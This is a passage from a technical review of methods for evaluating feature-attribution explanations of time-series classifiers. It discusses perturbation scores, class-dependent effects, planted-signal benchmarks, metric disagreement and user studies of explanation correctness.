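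$$\mathrm{ASI} = \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl[\,w_1 b + w_2\,(1-d) + w_3\,c(r, r') + w_4\,(1-c(x, x'))\,\bigr],$$

where $x'$ is the altered series and $r'$ its new attribution. A lower score is better. The term $b$ is 0 if the predicted class flips and 1 if it stays the same. The distance $d$ compares the predicted probabilities before and after, and runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The function $c$ is the Pearson correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It rewards a series that still resembles the original and an attribution that no longer does. Users set the four weights themselves.

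The most debatable requirement is that the attribution must change. Schlegel and Keim want attributions to form a separate cluster for each class, so that a flipped series moves from one cluster to the other. But if a model only checks whether measurement 200 exceeds some limit, a faithful saliency map should mark measurement 200 on both sides of the limit, and the ASI would penalise it for that.

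The score also depends heavily on the weights. The main experiments use 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 3, so similarity to the original series makes up 60% of the total weight and the flip only 10%. The weights and the score are both defined as lying between zero and one, but with a weight of 3 the score can reach 1.25. An unaltered series gets 0.50 with these settings. Suppose a perturbation flips the class with a probability distance of 0.6, and neither the new series nor its attribution correlates with the old one. It gets 0.54, which is worse than the unaltered series.

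Schlegel and Keim tried the indicator on the same three datasets with a convolutional network and a ResNet. As they had expected, it separated the attribution methods where the number of flips was nearly constant. On ElectricDevices, GradientSHAP scored best, but when they changed the weights to 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, DeepLIFTSHAP did. They preferred the second setting because it agreed better with two-dimensional projections of a whole dataset's attributions, in which they looked for clusters that matched the classes. They therefore chose the weights by visual inspection, which the 2019 paper was meant to avoid. Even so, the scores and projections did not always agree. For the ResNet on FordB, the SHAP variants scored worse than the gradient-based methods but formed clearer clusters.

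It remains unclear how KernelSHAP and occlusion would perform, because both needed more tuning and computing time than the authors could give them. The experiment also uses only one perturbation per dataset, chosen from the earlier flip counts. After those counts, the authors added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, to reduce overfitting. They then saw fewer flips, and concede that a different perturbation might now work best. They also want to add a check that the altered series still looks like real data. Šimić and colleagues object that the indicator ignores the points an attribution method marks as irrelevant. If changing those points flips the prediction just as easily, a good score may only mean that the perturbation disrupts the model wherever it is applied.

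## Whether a high score means a good explanation

In the flip counts that Schlegel and Keim published for engine noise in 2023, most ties are around 1,743 series on FordA and 1,777 on FordB. These totals are close to the size of the smaller class, which according to Baer and colleagues makes up 48.7% of the FordA training data and 48.8% of the FordB training data, or about 1,754 and 1,774 series.

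This match would occur if the network assigned almost any heavily altered recording to class B. Every recording it had placed in class A would then flip, every recording in class B would stay there, and the total would equal the size of class A, regardless of which points the attribution method picked. The totals alone don't prove this happened, but Baer and colleagues also suspected from the 2023 counts that something other than the attributions was limiting the number of flips.

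Schlegel and Keim noticed a related problem in their FordB network. They speculated that it had learned to assign recordings to one class if their values fell within a certain range, perhaps at specific time points, and to put everything else in the other class. They wrote that such a model is more like an outlier detector than the classifier they wanted. Almost any damage to a recording could push it out of the learned range and flip its predicted class. This doesn't explain every result, though, because KernelSHAP's 3,472 flips on FordB are far more than the number of recordings in either class.

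### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

A test that changes only the highest-ranked points can't distinguish a good ranking from a fragile model. Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, argued that the most common test misleads on time series for this reason. They proposed the Perturbation Effect Size, a metric that accounts for both ends of the ranking. The 2019 random control guards against the same error, but a random selection usually includes some relevant points, so comparing against the lowest-ranked points should give a sharper contrast.

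Baer and colleagues use a close relative, the degradation score, which other researchers had introduced for images. The test changes the points of a series twice, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. After each step $i$ it records the model's confidence in the class, $q_i^{\text{most}}$ or $q_i^{\text{least}}$. The score is the average gap over $m$ steps:

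$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(q_i^{\text{least}} - q_i^{\text{most}}\right).$$

Suppose confidence falls to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 when the most relevant points are changed first, but only to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 when the least relevant are changed first. The gaps are 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65, so the score, which is their average, is 0.50. Scores can range from −1 to 1. A score of zero means the order made no difference on average, and a negative score means the supposedly irrelevant points mattered more.

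This removes the false credit in the example where the network assigns everything to class B. If confidence in class A drops equally fast in both orders, the attribution method scores zero. But even a perfect attribution would score about zero on a recording that starts in class B, because the network's confidence stays high in both orders.

### How one class can supply the whole score

Baer and colleagues looked for such differences between classes in four datasets: FordA, FordB, ElectricDevices and Wafer, another collection of industrial sensor data. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset. They tested saliency, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion on 300 test series per class, changing 2% of the points at a time until they had changed 50%.

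To expose the differences, they subtract a penalty from the mean score. With two classes whose mean scores are $a$ and $b$, the penalty at full strength is half the gap between them. If both classes contain equally many series, the overall mean is $(a+b)/2$, and the adjusted score becomes

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2} = \min(a,b).$$

The adjusted score is then the score of the weaker class, so one can calculate the stronger class's score from the two published figures. The table shows this calculation for InceptionTime on FordA, with zero as the replacement value.

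| Method | Mean score | Adjusted score (weaker class) | Stronger class, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | −0.096 | −0.197 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.346 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.149 | 0.000 | 0.298 |
| Occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |

For every method in the table, one class scores almost exactly zero and the other accounts for the result, good or bad. The mean of 0.173 for integrated gradients, for example, comes entirely from one class. Baer and colleagues plot the classes separately for FordB, and their plots show a similar pattern. Scores for class 0 cluster near zero, while class 1 accounts for both the high scores of integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and occlusion and the negative scores of saliency.

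The high scores are still useful. Occlusion and SmoothGrad differ by a wide margin in the stronger class, and the adjusted score discards that information. A zero in the weaker class may also be due to the classifier rather than the attribution method. For example, an engine classifier might detect the sound of a fault and label every other recording "normal". Deleting parts of a normal recording would not create a fault, so no ranking of its points could score well. The adjustment works better as a warning that a benchmark depends on one class than as a way to rank methods.

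The warning matters most when the classes differ in size. In the Wafer test data, one class makes up 89.2% of the series. If a method scored 0.5 on that class and zero on the other, its mean over the full test set would be 0.446. If the scores were swapped, the mean would be 0.054, even though the method would work equally well on one class in both cases. Baer and colleagues avoided this distortion by sampling the same number of series from each class.

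On ElectricDevices, which has seven classes, the penalty lowers the scores less. Under zero replacement, the score for Occlusion on the ResNet falls only from 0.271 to 0.226. But the multi-class penalty averages the gaps over all pairs of classes, so it can hide a failure on a single class. If six classes scored 0.3 and the seventh scored zero, the adjusted score would still be 0.214. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging may understate the problem.

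They also replaced points with fixed values between −2 and 2 while leaving the attributions unchanged. For integrated gradients with InceptionTime on FordA, the adjusted score was 0.001 with a replacement value of 0.5 and −0.100 with −1.5. The choice of replacement value can therefore change the result from neutral to negative. The perturbations with the highest mean scores also tended to have the largest differences between classes, so choosing a perturbation for its high scores may also select for large class differences.

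The choice of replacement can greatly change an explanation method's score. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that scores whole regions of a series instead of single points, and generates a plausible stretch of signal to represent a missing region. On 24 FordA series, the method's faithfulness score was 0.864 when the test also replaced regions with generated signal, but 0.048 when the test used a neutral replacement. The first test favors the method because it resembles the way the method computes its explanations. The second may make the classifier unreliable by giving it signals unlike its training data. Neither score is therefore enough on its own to judge how faithful the explanations are.

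To reduce that confusion, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, add random amounts of perturbation to the training data and later use the same kind of perturbation to evaluate the attributions. Like ROAR, this ensures that the model has seen altered series before, but it needs no retraining. However, the evaluator must control training. Someone who receives an already trained engine classifier can only test a different model, trained to tolerate gaps, and that model's explanations may not apply to the original.

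### Tests with a planted signal

Nobody knows which measurements ought to be relevant in real engine noise, so Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) made their own data for *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* Each series is 150 points of random noise with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern is a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. The two classes contain the same kind of pattern, but it differs either in height (twice as high in class 1) or in length (60 points versus 30). Four patterns and two kinds of difference give eight datasets.

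The researchers trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset. Accuracy was at least 90%, except that InceptionTime reached 72% on pulses of different heights. They explained the predictions with saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion, and judged every attribution in two ways. The first was the degradation score, which they computed by replacing values with zero or random noise.

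The second judged how well high relevance coincided with the planted pattern. They lowered a relevance threshold step by step. At each threshold they calculated precision, the share of selected points that lie inside the pattern, and recall, the share of the pattern already selected. The area under the resulting curve summarises the ranking. Because a longer pattern is easier to hit by chance, they rescaled the area:

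$$\mathrm{AUC\text{-}PR}' = \frac{\mathrm{AUC\text{-}PR} - p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of the series that the pattern occupies. Zero now corresponds to chance and 1 to a perfect ranking. For a pattern of 60 points, $p$ is 0.4, so a raw area of 0.7 becomes 0.5.

The attributions were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when judged by true location, but better for class 0 in six of the eight when judged by the degradation score. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291 across datasets and classes, so a high score on one measure gave little indication of the score on the other.

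For sine waves on the ResNet, with zero as the replacement, integrated gradients had a degradation score of 0.778 for the low waves and −0.067 for the high ones. Its location scores were 0.170 and 0.262, so it located the high waves slightly better. Someone who saw only the degradation scores would conclude that the method explained the low waves very well and failed on the high ones.

Part of the disagreement between classes may come from the design. The researchers changed as many points as the pattern contained, so in the datasets with different lengths they changed 30 points for class 0 and 60 for class 1. This difference cannot explain the conflicts in the datasets with different heights, where every pattern had 60 points.

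A more fundamental reply is that the location score depends on where the signal lies, while the degradation score depends on what the model uses. A network can recognise a raised level from its two edges and ignore the flat part in between. A faithful heatmap would then mark only the edges and score poorly on location. Turbé and colleagues had already raised this objection to an earlier benchmark with planted signals, and added that a network may use information outside the planted region. Baer and colleagues accept that models may legitimately rely on such sparse markers.

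The reply defends the perturbation test as a measure of faithfulness, but this defense holds only if changing points reveals what the model uses. Some results are hard to reconcile with that assumption. On a ResNet that classified every test series correctly, saliency located the longer of the two raised levels fairly well, with a location score of 0.483. Its degradation score was about −0.14 with either replacement, so changing the points it ranked lowest did more damage than changing those it ranked highest. The network may have relied on the low-ranked points, or the replacements may have created misleading evidence. Knowing where the planted signal lies isn't enough to tell which, because it doesn't show how the network works.

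The study undermines the common practice of drawing conclusions about the data from a high perturbation score. An engineer who wants to know where a fault appears in a recording needs both a heatmap that is faithful to the model and a model that uses the fault itself.

### Twenty metrics that often disagree

Other metrics exist besides perturbation tests, but using more of them does not guarantee a clear answer. LATEC, a benchmark by Schlegel and El-Assady with Klein and colleagues, tests 17 methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations with different models and datasets. The data are images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. LATEC does not include time series, so its rankings do not show which method to use on engine noise.

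The metrics fall into three groups: faithfulness, robustness to small changes, and complexity, which rewards concise explanations. Klein and colleagues checked whether the metrics within each group gave a method similar ranks, comparing the spread of ranks with that expected from a random ranking. On images, the metrics agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods. They agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFTSHAP. The choice of network or dataset had little effect on overall disagreement.

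A researcher who uses only one metric can get a favourable result for occlusion that another metric contradicts. Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods separately under many metrics and reporting both the average and the spread of the ranks. GradientSHAP, which they call Expected Gradients, performed best. However, agreement among metrics does not prove that an explanation is correct, because several of their faithfulness metrics remove or alter parts of the input and can share the weaknesses of perturbation tests.

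They found one such shared weakness among the three complexity metrics, which hardly ever disagreed. All three treat every pixel separately and give better scores to explanations that mark very few pixels, wherever they lie. A heatmap with one compact, readable patch can therefore count as more complex than one with scattered pixels. Such a metric would have the same flaw on a heartbeat recording, where a doctor would look for a continuous shape.

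### What analysts and other people do with the explanations

Perturbation scores can influence which explanation a person sees. The visual tool that Schlegel, Oelke, Keim and El-Assady presented in 2023 first applies up to nine attribution methods and ranks them with the perturbation tests from 2019. It shows the analyst the results from best to worst, optionally alongside a random baseline. It then projects the attributions of the whole dataset onto two-dimensional maps, where series with similar explanations lie close together. The analyst can select a series, view its heatmap, edit its values and watch the prediction change.

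Two signal-processing engineers gave feedback during development, using FordA and a small convolutional network with 89% test accuracy. They noticed that the heatmaps for one recording differed between methods. They edited single points with high relevance, but the prediction hardly changed. When they lowered a whole region around a relevant point and smoothed the transition, the predicted class changed. The engineers suspected that the network associated lower values with a normal engine.

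Their experience supports the 2019 argument for changing stretches as well as points, but it is weak evidence about the heatmaps because the paper describes no comparable edit to a region that the heatmap left unmarked. If lower values generally push this network toward predicting a normal engine, lowering another region might have worked too. The researchers also report that changing single points flips the same network's prediction in many cases. They had expected the attributions to highlight important regions, but the attributions mostly marked isolated points. They call their evaluation metrics "imperfect" and dependent on parameters, so the tool's initial ranking gives the analyst a starting point but doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

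Even an explanation known to be correct may not help its reader. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw artificial curves of 200 points and had to predict whether a simulated AI would choose class A or B. The AI chose A when a curve had a planted peak and B when it had a planted valley, but participants had to work out this rule themselves. Random ups and downs of similar size hid the planted feature, so participants needed a heatmap to show them where to look.

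The researchers divided the participants into four groups and shifted the heatmaps to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the planted feature. At 70%, the shift was nine measurements. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would get half right.

| Overlap with the true feature | Mean share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
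| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People did significantly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with a fully correct heatmap. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and lowering the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Making an explanation 15 percentage points more correct may therefore help a reader considerably or not at all, depending on how correct it was to begin with.

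Individual results also differed widely from the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others scored near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the peaks and valleys that determined the class. Confidence was also a poor measure of understanding. At 55% overlap, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group scored barely above guessing.

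The study used no trained model, and it defined correctness as overlap with the planted feature. The simulated AI used exactly that feature, so what it used could not differ from where the signal was. Baer and colleagues leave open whether a perturbation score measures the same kind of correctness. A method that scores highest on a perturbation test with a real engine classifier may therefore produce heatmaps that help people less than the fully correct ones in the study did.
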